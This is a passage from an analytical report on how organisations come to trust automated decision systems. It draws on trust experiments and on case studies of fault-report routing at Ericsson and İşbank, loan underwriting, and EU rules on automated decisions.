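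The remaining difference is expertise, which matters most for organisations. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The staff whom an organisation asks to review a system are usually experienced in the work, will see the system's errors, and may regard it as a rival to their own judgement, all of which makes aversion more likely. The executives who buy the system are more like the lay participants in the 2019 study, since they have probably seen few of its mistakes.

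### Why one failure outweighs one success

Studies that measure trust several times find that it falls faster than it rises. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants rated their trust in an automated car at successive road intersections. Trust grew gradually while the car was reliable, dropped sharply once people noticed that the car was imperfect, and recovered gradually over the seventh to ninth intersections, when the car was reliable again. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls this unequal effect negativity bias and lists it as one of three regular properties of trust in automation. The other two are that trust changes step by step from its previous level and that an average person's trust settles down with repeated use.

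The inequality need not be a bias, despite its name. Suppose a clerk believes the claims software is right with probability m, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on n earlier cases. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, a correct decision raises the belief by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and a wrong one lowers it by m/(n + 1). A failure therefore counts m/(1 − m) times as much as a success. The two count equally at a belief of 50%, but one failure cancels nine successes at 90% and 49 at 98%. A rational clerk who thinks highly of a system will lose trust suddenly and regain it slowly, because errors are more surprising than correct decisions.

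The formula may also explain part of the reaction in the 2015 experiments. People know their own abilities from long experience, so n is large and a few bad forecasts should barely change their confidence in themselves. The model was new to them, so n was small. In Study 4 the human was a stranger, and people did lose confidence in the stranger after seeing the results. But they lost only about half as much as they did in the model, even though the stranger's errors were larger. Unfamiliarity is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

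### How fast people learn from a record

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, directly compared people's learning with Bayes' rule. They asked 240 American adults to work through ten cases in each of three tasks, with help from what appeared to be one AI system. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on detecting grammar errors, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on answering questions about pictures. In each case, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next case right.

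Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly people held their initial beliefs by asking them, at the start of each task, what they would think if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who expects one answer to change their mind a lot holds their belief weakly, and Bayes' rule then gives how far each later answer should move it. Participants' beliefs moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far (52%) as they should have under the rule.

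Suppose a person believes an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as ten earlier cases would justify, and the AI then gets three of ten cases right. Under Bayes' rule, the person's estimate would fall to 55%. Someone who adjusted about half as much after each case would end at 67%, even though the system's true rate was 30%.

The figure of one half is somewhat uncertain. Many participants gave inconsistent answers to the hypothetical questions, and the strictest check left 3,430 revisions from 7,200 cases. Looser checks gave similar results, between 47% and 49%. However, errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs would tend to make them look slower to revise those beliefs than they were, and the looser checks do not fix this.

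Slow learning can be compatible with people abandoning a model after 15 forecasts, because the two findings concern different things. Biswas and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved, while the notable 2015 result was how many people switched their choice. A person who learns slowly can still switch suddenly if they rated the algorithm and the human almost equally to begin with. Participants in 2026 could also change their minds from case to case, so they never had to reject the AI for good.

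When they did decide, participants relied on their beliefs about the AI and about themselves. Ten points more confidence in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about a fifth. Ten points more confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%, if their confidence in the AI stayed the same. Participants also rated the AI's accuracy about eight percentage points higher before a task began for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Two managers who see the same record may therefore reach different conclusions for some time, and at half speed the gap will take longer to close.

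### Carrying a judgement from one task to another

Participants in the same experiment also carried their opinion of the AI into the next task. If they ended one task believing it ten points more accurate, they began the next believing it about three points more accurate, or about four by a simpler statistical method. Some of this could be because some people are optimistic about everything. But the order of the tasks was random, and people who had just seen the AI do well expected more of it at the start of the next task than people who had just seen it do badly, so experience must account for some of the effect.

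Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard seems too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with one system, and they might reasonably suspect that a system that makes mistakes on one task would also make them on another. Here that inference misled them, because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task independently.

An insurer that extends its software from freezer claims to flood claims could make the same mistake and stop checking too soon. Early errors on flood claims could also make the insurer trust the software less on freezer claims, where it is reliable.

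### When the error is unfair

The experiments so far tested reactions to inaccurate forecasts, whereas an online experiment on hiring tested reactions to unfair shortlists. Participants imagined selecting trainees for an insurance company, and in each of 12 rounds they received a shortlist from either a human colleague or an automated system. In rounds five to eight the shortlists were mostly male, although the applicant pool was balanced and the company had named diversity as a goal. Before round nine, participants received an apology and an assurance that the problem had been solved. The analysis covered 121 people in Germany, nearly all of them psychology students.

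At the start, participants trusted the colleague more than the system. They rated the system lower on ability but higher on integrity, which here meant making unbiased and objective decisions. The unfair shortlists then reduced trust in the colleague more than trust in the system, contrary to the researchers' prediction, which was based on earlier work on automation. One explanation is that people infer prejudice more readily from a colleague's biased choices than from a machine's. If so, people may be slower to notice an automated system's discrimination than its inaccuracy. The apology restored more trust in the colleague than in the system, perhaps because people expect a colleague to learn from a mistake.

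The difference in trust hardly affected what participants did. They accepted 73% of the colleague's shortlists and 69% of the system's in the first four rounds, 27% and 28% during the biased rounds, and 73% and 69% again afterwards. These figures are weak evidence of the apology's effect, because it came together with balanced shortlists. Participants could inspect each list, so they could accept a good one without trusting its source, a protection that a company would lack if it had removed review.

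The researchers had warned half of the participants at the start that their source sometimes made errors. For the automated system, this warning increased the loss of trust but also strengthened the recovery. After the apology, warned participants accepted 74% of the system's shortlists, while the others accepted 62%. Most of the effects on trust were no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back participants they had excluded for misremembering details of the experiment, so these effects are a weak basis for advising suppliers to admit to errors in advance.

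People do not always forgive human errors, and they may not trust an AI more for catching them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people use a simulated service in which a human adviser drew up a university course schedule. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, and in some versions an AI assistant found the error. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, but those who saw an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. Seeing the AI make the correction did not raise their trust in it. If this holds elsewhere, a system that quietly prevents mistakes could earn trust more slowly than its record deserves. However, each participant had only one session, which gave the AI little time to build a reputation.

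### From participants to organisations

Aversion cost participants little in these experiments. In Study 1 of the 2015 experiments, those who bet on themselves instead of the model gave up 40 cents on average. The model was also not very accurate in absolute terms, since fewer than one in five of its forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test algorithms many times more accurate than the human, and they expect that a large enough advantage would overcome the aversion. People might react less strongly, or at least less often, to errors by claims software that is right 98% of the time. Managers who override a pricing system have more to lose than 40 cents, but they also have knowledge and targets that the participants did not.

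The participants also decided alone and for themselves, after 10 or 15 cases. At an insurer, the managers who decide whether review continues are often not the staff who see the errors, and they may decide as a group. A committee can insist on a written record for each type of claim, which would help when people learn slowly or carry over judgements from other tasks. But one member who remembers a spectacular mistake can dominate the committee. Experiments on people working alone cannot show which happens more often.

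The most important difference between these experiments and organisations' use of algorithms is probably feedback. Participants usually learned the right answer within moments, whereas lenders and insurers often learn it late or not at all. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people will use algorithms more willingly when they do not see the errors. If they are right, human review makes staff more reluctant to drop it, because it shows them the system's mistakes. Once review ends, staff see far fewer of those mistakes, and their confidence in the system can rise even if its decisions do not improve.

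## Ericsson's automatic routing of fault reports

Engineers at Ericsson still see when software misroutes a fault report, even after human review has ended, because the report reaches people who cannot fix the fault. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice*, by Markus Borg and four colleagues, follows this software from prototype to daily use. It may be the closest existing record of how staff at one firm came to trust such a system. But the study did not measure trust at regular intervals, and its account of the early years relies on the memories of nine interviewees, checked against meeting minutes. Two of the nine had built the software and later became co-authors of the paper.

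Thousands of engineers in several countries develop Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems. The systems consist of more than 20 modules, from applications down to radio hardware, and over 1,000 engineers work on the largest. Each morning, engineers from every module look through the new fault reports and claim any that are obviously theirs. A few very senior engineers, the coordinators, then meet to assign the rest. If a report goes to the wrong module, the engineers there pass it on, and a difficult report can change hands several times.

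### A missed target and a smaller ambition

Ericsson and its academic partners worked on prototypes from 2011 to 2016. *Automated Bug Assignment* (2015) reports accuracies of 50% to 89% in controlled experiments with large sets of past reports. In March 2017 Ericsson asked a developer to turn the research into an internal product, Trouble Report Routing (TRR), and told him two weeks would be enough. He first demonstrated it in May. For about a year after that, TRR only attached a note to each new report naming the modules most likely to be responsible, and people still made every assignment.

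TRR routed about 50% of fault reports correctly, compared with 75–78% for the manual process. In the summer of 2018, a line manager said the project would close unless accuracy reached 70% by November. Further work raised accuracy to about 65%, and Ericsson put the project on hold.

However, the team had noticed that TRR was much more accurate for one module. At a two-day workshop at the end of 2018, the team and that module's representatives agreed that TRR should route only the reports for which its confidence was highest. TRR made its first assignment without human intervention on 10 April 2019. Three modules took part at first, three more joined later that month, and all the 4G and 5G modules had joined by the end of the year. By late 2021 TRR was routing at least three times as many reports as it had before the summer of 2020, partly because Ericsson was rolling out more 5G systems and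 partly because the team had lowered the confidence thresholds.

TRR may never have met the 70% target. The study gives TRR's accuracy across all reports as around 50% in one place and about 62.5% in another. Ericsson kept TRR because the company started looking for the reports it could route well instead of asking whether it could route them all.

### How the threshold works

TRR learns from past reports and the modules that closed them. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which the team chose over the more elaborate prototypes because it was easier to maintain and nearly as accurate. The inputs are the words in the report, with rare words counting for more, and details such as its severity and country of origin. For each new report, TRR scores each module on how likely it is to resolve the fault.

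If one module's score is above the confidence threshold, TRR sends the report straight to that module. If not, it attaches a note listing the highest-scoring modules, adding them until their scores total 80%, and the coordinators decide where the report goes, using or ignoring the note. A module's engineers can also ask for an email whenever the module scores around 50%, which gives them time to claim the report or comment on it before the coordinators meet.

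The threshold let Ericsson automate some assignments long before TRR was good enough to make them all, and automate more later by lowering it. Many modules asked for a threshold of 98% or 99%, but a manager in one high-level module was happy with about 50%, which surprised her colleagues. She reasoned that coordinators tended to send doubtful reports to her module anyway, so TRR's mistakes would make little difference to her.

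Her estimates suggest why other modules were more cautious. She estimated that a misrouted report wastes five to ten hours of work. Assigning a report by hand takes three coordinators about two minutes, or six minutes of labour in total. By the logic of the review condition, and ignoring delays, automatic routing saves work only if it is at most one or two percentage points less accurate than the coordinators. In 2018 TRR was at least 25 points less accurate across all reports, so routing everything automatically would have wasted more than an hour per report on average to save those six minutes.

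TRR was roughly as accurate as the manual process on the reports for which its confidence was high. It has routed these reports, about 30% of the total, automatically, and 75% of the assignments were correct. However, the manual figure covers all reports, and the high-confidence ones are probably easier for people too, so the coordinators might have done better on the same 30%. For the remaining 70%, the study's two figures for overall accuracy imply that TRR's first guess was right between 39% and 57% of the time, which is a good reason to leave those reports to people.

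A 95% threshold on TRR's scores does not guarantee 95% accuracy. In 29% of reports, the leading module scored above 95%. This is close to the share that TRR routed automatically, and if the two groups were largely the same, only about 75% of assignments scoring above 95% were correct. Some of the gap comes from how the study measures accuracy. It counts an assignment as correct only if the first module to receive the report also closes it, and some faults properly need work from several modules. An organisation should check how accurate past assignments at a given score were before lowering the threshold to that score.

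### Why repairs became faster

Borg and colleagues estimate that Ericsson resolved reports 21% faster when TRR routed them. TRR is most confident about clear, well-written reports, which engineers would probably fix quickly whoever routed them, so a simple comparison of averages would not have isolated its effect. Because the researchers could not switch TRR off for randomly chosen teams, they tried to remove this bias statistically.

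The researchers worked with Ericsson's experts to draw a diagram of what causes what. In it, a report's quality and difficulty affect both TRR's uncertainty and the repair time. Routing affects the total time only through how soon a module receives the report and whether it is the right module. If the diagram is correct, comparing reports with the same level of uncertainty removes the bias. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that predicted the logarithm of the handling time from TRR's uncertainty and whether a machine or a person had routed the report. The 21% is the difference in handling time associated with machine routing when uncertainty is held constant.

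The weakness is that uncertainty largely determines whether TRR or a person routes a report. At any one threshold, TRR should route either almost all reports with a given score or almost none of them. Reports with the same score can be compared mainly because thresholds differed between modules and changed over time, but the regression adjusts for neither module nor date. If modules with low thresholds were also quicker at repairs, for example, the estimate would attribute some of their speed to TRR.

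Some gain is still plausible, because the coordinators meet only once a day. For about half of the reports that TRR routed, the next meeting was more than eight hours away. One of the developers described a report that someone in North America opened between 2 and 3 a.m., Central European Time. TRR routed it at 4 a.m. and a team in Asia picked it up within an hour. Under the manual process it would probably have waited until about 10 a.m. for an assignment, and then until the next working day in Asia. TRR is about as accurate as the manual process, so most of the time saved probably came from deciding sooner.

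### What raised and lowered trust

The project manager of the first module to adopt automatic routing championed it. When the project's funding was uncertain, he had his module support the developers. He told them he could cope with two or three "hiccups", and used his contacts to win over other parts of the company. TRR also worked best in his module, so the module's good experience was weak evidence of how TRR would do elsewhere.

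The manager who favoured a 50% threshold compared TRR with the manual process it replaced. She found that it misrouted fewer reports to her module than hurried coordinators had, and she thought her staff now spent perhaps two hours a week sorting reports, down from 20. At the other extreme, the maintenance leader of a large module near the bottom of the system said 80% accuracy was not good enough and wanted at least 85%, more than the manual process achieved.

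He had a stronger case than that comparison suggests. TRR predicts which module will eventually close a report, but low-level engineers often can't start work until the modules above them have traced the fault through their own parts of the system. If TRR skips those modules, the study can count the assignment as correct even when it is useless to the engineers who receive it. Borg and colleagues suggest that TRR could instead predict which module should start the investigation.

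Batches of unfamiliar faults were especially damaging. A line manager in the same low-level module said that five similar reports about something new might arrive within a week and all go to the wrong place. TRR had no comparable reports to learn from, so it made the same mistake each time. The five errors together provided little more evidence than one would have, but they took five times as much work to correct. For a while, the engineers responsible for radio asked the team to stop routing reports to them automatically.

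Removing people from the decision also relieved coordinators, because module teams could no longer blame them for every unwelcome report. But the project manager who had championed TRR said "you just cannot fight a machine" and admitted that a module team with a misrouted report now had nobody to argue with.

One coordinator thought adoption had been fairly smooth because modules could try recommendations first and opt in to automatic routing later. But the low-level module had at first opted out, and the TRR team feared that exempting it would set a bad example. Its maintenance leader still objected when the researchers interviewed him, so the fact that every module used TRR by the end of 2019 does not show that every module trusted it. TRR replaced work done by coordinators, but of the three interviewed, only one knew that it routed reports automatically. Another believed it only made recommendations,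 and the third was unsure.

The researchers concluded that data management was not a major obstacle, because the reports were internal and mostly well structured, but staff still worried about the quality of the data in them. The line manager in the low-level module said that reports were sometimes wrong and usually lacked some of the information needed to locate the fault. He believed that TRR would be right 95% of the time if it read the log files attached to the reports. However, Ericsson had already tested something similar on about 10,000 reports from nine modules, and adding data from logs and alarms had not improved accuracy. A simple classifier may not benefit from the logs, even though engineers find them useful.

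When a module's team was angry about an assignment, the developers could use a browser tool to show which words had led to the assignment, and this settled some arguments. They did not show these explanations to everyone, and two interviewees said they did not want to see them.

Some colleagues suggested that TRR could also rate how critical a fault was, but even the champion thought this would be "complete suicide", because the most serious rating obliges staff to work at the weekend.

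### Why İşbank could automate every assignment

İşbank, Turkey's largest private bank, went much further with a similar system. Its help desk passes software problems to development teams at its subsidiary Softtech, as Aktas and Yilmaz describe in *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021). At first, clerks could press a button to see the system's suggestion, then accept or change it. Three months later, on 12 January 2018, the system began to assign every incoming report, about 380 a day, and clerks could no longer change its choices. Aktas and Yilmaz reported no objections to the change.

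The table compares the two firms. Ericsson's cost figure is one manager's estimate.

| | Ericsson | İşbank |
|---|---|---|
| Possible destinations | More than 20 modules | About 50 teams |
| Share assigned automatically | 30% | 100% |
| Accuracy of manual assignments | 75–78% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy of automatic assignments | 75% | 83.1% |
| Labour to assign one report by hand | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |
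| Cost of a wrong assignment | 5–10 hours | Not reported |
| Reduction in time to resolve a report | 21%, adjusted for uncertainty | 20%, before and after |

Borg and colleagues attribute Ericsson's greater difficulty mainly to its size and the complexity of its products. Size alone is not a very convincing explanation, because İşbank's system had more destinations to choose from and covered 489 products with about 100 million lines of code. Complexity is a better one, because it could account for TRR's poor accuracy across all reports and for the faults that have to be examined in several modules in turn.

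The time wasted by a misrouted report probably matters at least as much. At İşbank, automation saved 30 seconds of a clerk's time on each report and produced about three more wrong assignments per hundred. Counting labour alone, that saves time overall if a wrong assignment wastes less than about 15 minutes. If it wasted five to ten hours, as at Ericsson, the same loss of accuracy would waste an average of 10 to 20 minutes per report, many times what automation saved.

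İşbank and Softtech also changed their procedures, which probably made mistakes quicker to correct. Misassigned reports had usually gone back to the help desk, but now the team that received one passed it on directly. The system's wrong choices were often teams that worked closely with the right one, so they would frequently know where to send it. The average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days in the two months before the change to 2.61 days in the two months after. The new procedure and the software were introduced together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to each.

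Automatic routing also affected staff differently at the two companies. At İşbank, help-desk clerks wanted to be rid of a task that caused friction with the development teams, and those teams wanted to receive reports sooner. At Ericsson, staff working on high-level modules saved time, while those on the low-level module said they had more work. Aktas and Yilmaz also think it helped that nobody at İşbank felt threatened by the system. The Ericsson study found no fear of job losses either, so this cannot explain the contrast between the companies.

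The contrast may come partly from how the researchers gathered their evidence. The Ericsson team deliberately interviewed people with different opinions of TRR. Aktas and Yilmaz relied on meetings about the deployment and a survey of 14 volunteers from the 30 support staff who received the assignments. Eleven of the 14 agreed that the assignments were trustworthy. The survey left out the clerks who had lost control of the decision. Despite the absence of objections, staff telephoned soon after the launch to demand explanations for assignments, especially wrong ones.

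Aktas and Yilmaz developed explanations that listed the six words in a report that most influenced its assignment. Fourteen volunteers looked at 130 assignments and found 123 of the explanations helpful, but they rated 10 of the 13 wrong assignments as trustworthy. Aktas and Yilmaz suspect that those reports lacked information, so a person would have made the same mistakes. If so, an explanation can make staff more comfortable with a system without helping them notice its errors.

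Dropping review was much safer at both firms because the team that closes a report leaves a record of where it should have gone, so the firm can measure accuracy without paying anyone to recheck assignments. In simulations, İşbank's monitoring method detected a sudden five-point fall in accuracy in under three days on average, and a gradual fall of the same size in about a month. In İşbank's tests, a model trained on one month's reports was right 73% of the time in the following month but, without retraining, only 52% of the time a year later. The clerks' accuracy also fell when the teams were reorganised, and took about two and a half months to recover.

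The stakes are moderate at both firms. A misrouted report delays a repair and wastes engineers' time, which can be expensive, but the people who receive it usually notice the mistake and can forward the report. İşbank's system ran for years under these conditions. *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023) reports that it was still making every assignment in November 2021 and had made 301,752 by then.

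The Ericsson data run from 10 April 2019 to 28 February 2022. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* gives this period as 21 months, but it is nearly 35. The journal version appeared only in July 2024. More recent research at Ericsson, such as *CREST* (2025), uses language models for a different task, finding similar past fault reports. It is therefore unclear whether TRR now routes more than 30% of reports or has gained acceptance in the low-level module.

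## Loan underwriting: a high-stakes decision that was largely automated

A misrouted fault report wastes some hours of work at Ericsson, and the engineers who receive it usually notice. A bad loan can cost a lender thousands of dollars, and it looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying, often a year or two later. High stakes and slow feedback are reasons for an organisation to keep human review for a long time. Many lenders kept it for decades, but some now approve most of their loans without anyone reading the application.

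### From the loan officer to automatic approval

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. For much of the twentieth century, an American loan officer interviewed the applicant, looked at their pay and debts, and made a judgement. Credit scores turned part of that judgement into a number. The best-known, the FICO score, uses a person's credit record to estimate how likely they are to repay. Fair, Isaac and Company introduced its general form in 1989. At first, loan officers still made the decision and used the score as one more piece of evidence.

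Mortgage lenders went further in 1995, when Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae introduced Desktop Underwriter. The two companies buy mortgages from lenders, so they had repayment records from a large part of the American market. A lender entered the details of an application, and the system returned a recommendation. If the recommendation was favourable, the lender could usually sell the loan with less paperwork. If it was unfavourable, the application went to a human underwriter, who could still approve it. Ericsson later divided its fault reports in much the same way.

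Lenders had reason to rely on this software even if they did not trust it much. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could normally make a lender buy back a mortgage that broke their underwriting rules, but they relieved lenders of part of that responsibility for loans their own systems had accepted. A lender that followed a favourable recommendation was therefore better protected than one that relied on its own underwriter's judgement.

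Some online lenders have since removed the underwriter from most approvals. Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, uses machine learning to assess applicants for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In 2021 it said that more than two-thirds of its loans were fully automated. Upstart (2026) puts the share at more than 90%, "with no human intervention by Upstart". In 2025 the company arranged 1.5 million loans worth about $11 billion, an average of roughly $7,300 each. The value of the loans it arranged grew by 86% that year, while its staff grew by 18%.

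The 90% figure is a share of loans, not applications, so it leaves out refusals and applicants who give up when Upstart asks them for documents. It covers work by Upstart's staff, but not necessarily work by the banks' staff.

### Why a record was possible, and why it took years

Lenders get unusually good evidence about their own decisions. A large lender makes tens of thousands of similar loans a year, and borrowers' payments show which loans went well, so the lender doesn't need people to rework old cases. A default also causes a measurable financial loss, which the lender can weigh against the interest it would have earned. By the end of 2025, Upstart had more than 100 million repayment events in its training data. These are much less informative than 100 million separate loans would be, because one borrower who pays monthly for three years produces 36 of them.

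However, defaults take time to appear. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied an American car lender whose borrowers mostly had poor credit. The risk of default on its loans was low at first, rose quickly until about 24 months into the loan, and then declined. A lender that judged a new system after one year would see only a small part of the system's mistakes.

Human underwriters at this lender approved loans of which 23.5% defaulted, and the automated system's rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. By a rough calculation, a lender needs about 11,000 loans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical standard. The company made roughly 25,000 loans a year, so it could collect enough in about 11 months if it divided them equally between the underwriters and the system. It would then have to wait another two or three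 years to see which loans defaulted.

Waiting does not help with refused applicants, because the lender never sees whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem). At the end of 2025, Upstart tried to fill part of this gap by matching its past applicants with similar loans they had taken elsewhere. It reports that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much for loans it had not previously won as for other loans. Upstart made this claim to its shareholders, and the ratio could be large simply because the model hardly improved on the other loans. The method also provides no repayment data on people whom every lender refused, the group a cautious lender knows least about.

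### A lender that used people and software side by side

The car lender's evidence is unusually strong because the lender assigned applications at random. From 2013, each application had an even chance of going to a human underwriter or to a system that made the lending decision alone. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships went through this process, and 140,000 became loans. The rest did not, because the lender refused them or the dealership sold the loan to a rival with a better bid.

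The automated system was simple. Jansen and colleagues explain that it entered facts about the borrower into a regression equation fitted to past loans. The human underwriters used written guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier, then chose an interest rate suited to that tier.

| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
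| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Interest rate | About 18.7% | About 0.44 points higher |

These results are usually reported as 10.2% more profit and 6.8% fewer defaults for the system. Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term when the data stopped in July 2019, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the final profit on many of the others. On those 19,000 alone, the system's advantage was 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.7, which suggests that the estimates did not create the result. Borrowers paid slightly more interest, so they did not share in the gain.

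Part of the gap arose because the underwriters had incentives to serve interests other than the lender's. The lender restricted high-risk borrowers from taking loans above 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win an auction had reason to look for risky borrowers just below that line. Human-approved loans clustered there, at lower interest rates and to borrowers with weaker credit. For these loans, the system's profit advantage grew to about 7.5 points.

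The same loans show that early results can mislead. The system's extra advantage in defaults near the 125% line was only 0.4 percentage points after 12 months, which could easily have been chance, but it grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 after 36.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human results worsened as loans became riskier and more complex. This goes against the common advice to automate easy decisions first and leave hard ones to people. Automating the easy loans could save this lender labour, but most of the improvement in its decisions came from the hard ones. However, the underwriters in the experiment worked under particular guidelines and incentives, and a lender that paid its underwriters for loans that were repaid might find a smaller gap between them and the software.

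*Human vs. Machine* (2020), a preliminary draft by Jansen and colleagues, mentions that the lender sent more loans to the system near the end of the period because its managers had grown more confident in it. By the calculation above, the lender could have seen the difference in defaults in the first year's loans by about 2016. It seems to have moved more slowly than the evidence required, and so earned lower profits on some 12,000 loans a year. Managers may not have analysed the data as the researchers later did, or they may have wanted to keep experienced underwriters for some other reason.

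### What people can add to a score

The car lender's experiment tested software against people, but many lenders combine the two. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when lenders have more freedom to change a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders in the study were companies that let business customers pay later for goods. All used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering that limit.

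Before the experiment, many lenders' own rules restricted departures from the recommendation, and staff had to attach the platform's credit report to each approval. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could use their judgement and still meet this requirement. Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total.

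Late payments then fell by 13% more among customers of the lenders with the slider than among the other lenders' customers. Nearly all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where many lenders competed for a customer, the lenders with the slider had more late payments. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders accepted the extra risk to win business, since their orders rose more than the other lenders'.

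Even before the slider appeared, the credit that lenders gave differed from the software's recommendation by an average of 62%, so the slider did not create a clean contrast between people and software. The platform did not store the slider movements, and the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. They also had only two months of results, and one researcher sat on the platform's advisory board. The short period is less of a weakness here than it would be for car loans, because a trade customer's bill is due within weeks. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), likewise reports that credit risk fell further and orders rose more among lenders with the slider.

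The value of discretion therefore depends on whether the person knows something that the model does not. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, reach a similar conclusion about a fintech company where loan officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on soft information, which is hard to capture on a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. How reviewers approach the task may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations.

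### Verified facts as a condition of automation

A credit model cannot tell a real salary from an invented one without other data to check it against. An officer who reads payslips checks the facts and judges the risk at the same time. If a lender removes the officer, it needs another way to confirm the applicant's identity, job and income. Applicants also have reason to influence the data. Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, note that some people deliberately create data to improve their credit score.

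Before the financial crisis of 2008, many American mortgage lenders accepted whatever income a borrower stated without checking it, and took losses as a result. Since 2014, federal rules have generally required lenders to verify the income or assets they rely on, using reasonably reliable third-party records. Banks must also verify the identity of new borrowers and have a procedure for cases where they cannot.

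In 2016 Fannie Mae began connecting such checks to Desktop Underwriter. If the borrower agrees, the system compares the income, employment and assets on the application with records from outside data services. When it can confirm an item, Fannie Mae relieves the lender of responsibility for its accuracy. When it can't, the application does not fail, but the lender has to go back to collecting payslips, tax forms or bank statements, and somebody has to look at them.

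These checks limit automation however good the credit model is. Suppose a lender can electronically confirm identity for 98% of applicants, income for 95% and employment for 90%. If failures on each check are unrelated, only about 84% of applications can go through without a person. A better model would not raise that share, but a connection to another payroll company might. Upstart's filings count a loan as fully automated only if no person was needed from the first rate request to the payout. Some of the growth in its automated share may therefore reflect better verification rather than greater trust in its predictions.

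According to Jansen and colleagues, the car lender in their experiment bids for a loan first and verifies the borrower's details over the next several days. If it cannot confirm them, it renegotiates and buys the loan at a discount. The lender can decide automatically on unverified facts because it has not yet paid the dealer. The benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia removed human review without a comparable safeguard.

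### Accurate data that changed its meaning

Information about a borrower can pass every check and still mislead a lender. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American borrowers received forbearance, which let them postpone payments without damaging their credit records. Their credit scores were correct under the usual rules but overstated how easily those borrowers could repay.

Khoei (2025) uses the pandemic in *When Models Fail* to ask why many car lenders still employ human underwriters if software does better. She studied loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors, for which American rules require detailed data. Because the lenders had not assigned applications to software or humans at random, she compared very similar borrowers just above and just below certain credit scores, where the chance of an automatic decision jumped.

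Before the pandemic, she found no significant difference in defaults between automated and human decisions. This is consistent with Jansen and colleagues' results, because the jumps occurred at fairly high credit scores, where people and software had performed alike. After the pandemic began, automated loans defaulted more often than human-approved ones. Lenders that automated everything also did worse than those that used both methods, mainly on loans to borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores and on loans that were large relative to the car's value.

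Loans approved by people also became smaller and had shorter terms relative to automated ones. Khoei infers that underwriters were giving less weight to inflated scores and anticipating layoffs in industries hit by the pandemic. That is plausible, but the loan data show only what underwriters approved, not why. The comparison between lenders is also weaker than the comparison within lenders, because companies that automate everything may differ from the rest in other ways.

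Khoei's findings limit what the car lender could conclude from its experiment, which ended in 2019. The 140,000 loans provided strong evidence about ordinary years but almost none about a sudden collapse in employment, and more loans from the same years would not have helped. A lender that wants protection against such a shock has to keep paying underwriters before it happens, even if their work looks unnecessary.

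Even lenders that had kept some underwriters sent them only a modestly larger share of loans during the pandemic. Khoei suggests that they could not send more because the underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow and expensive, especially then. Lenders also charged more for loans underwritten automatically, which may have covered some of the risk but could also have contributed to defaults.

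### How European law sets the pace

An American lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the main reasons, but US law gives applicants no general right to have a person make the decision. European Union law does, with exceptions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

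A lender can still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore allows a lender that meets one of these exceptions to provide human review only after the decision, and only to applicants who ask for it.

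On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally make each decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

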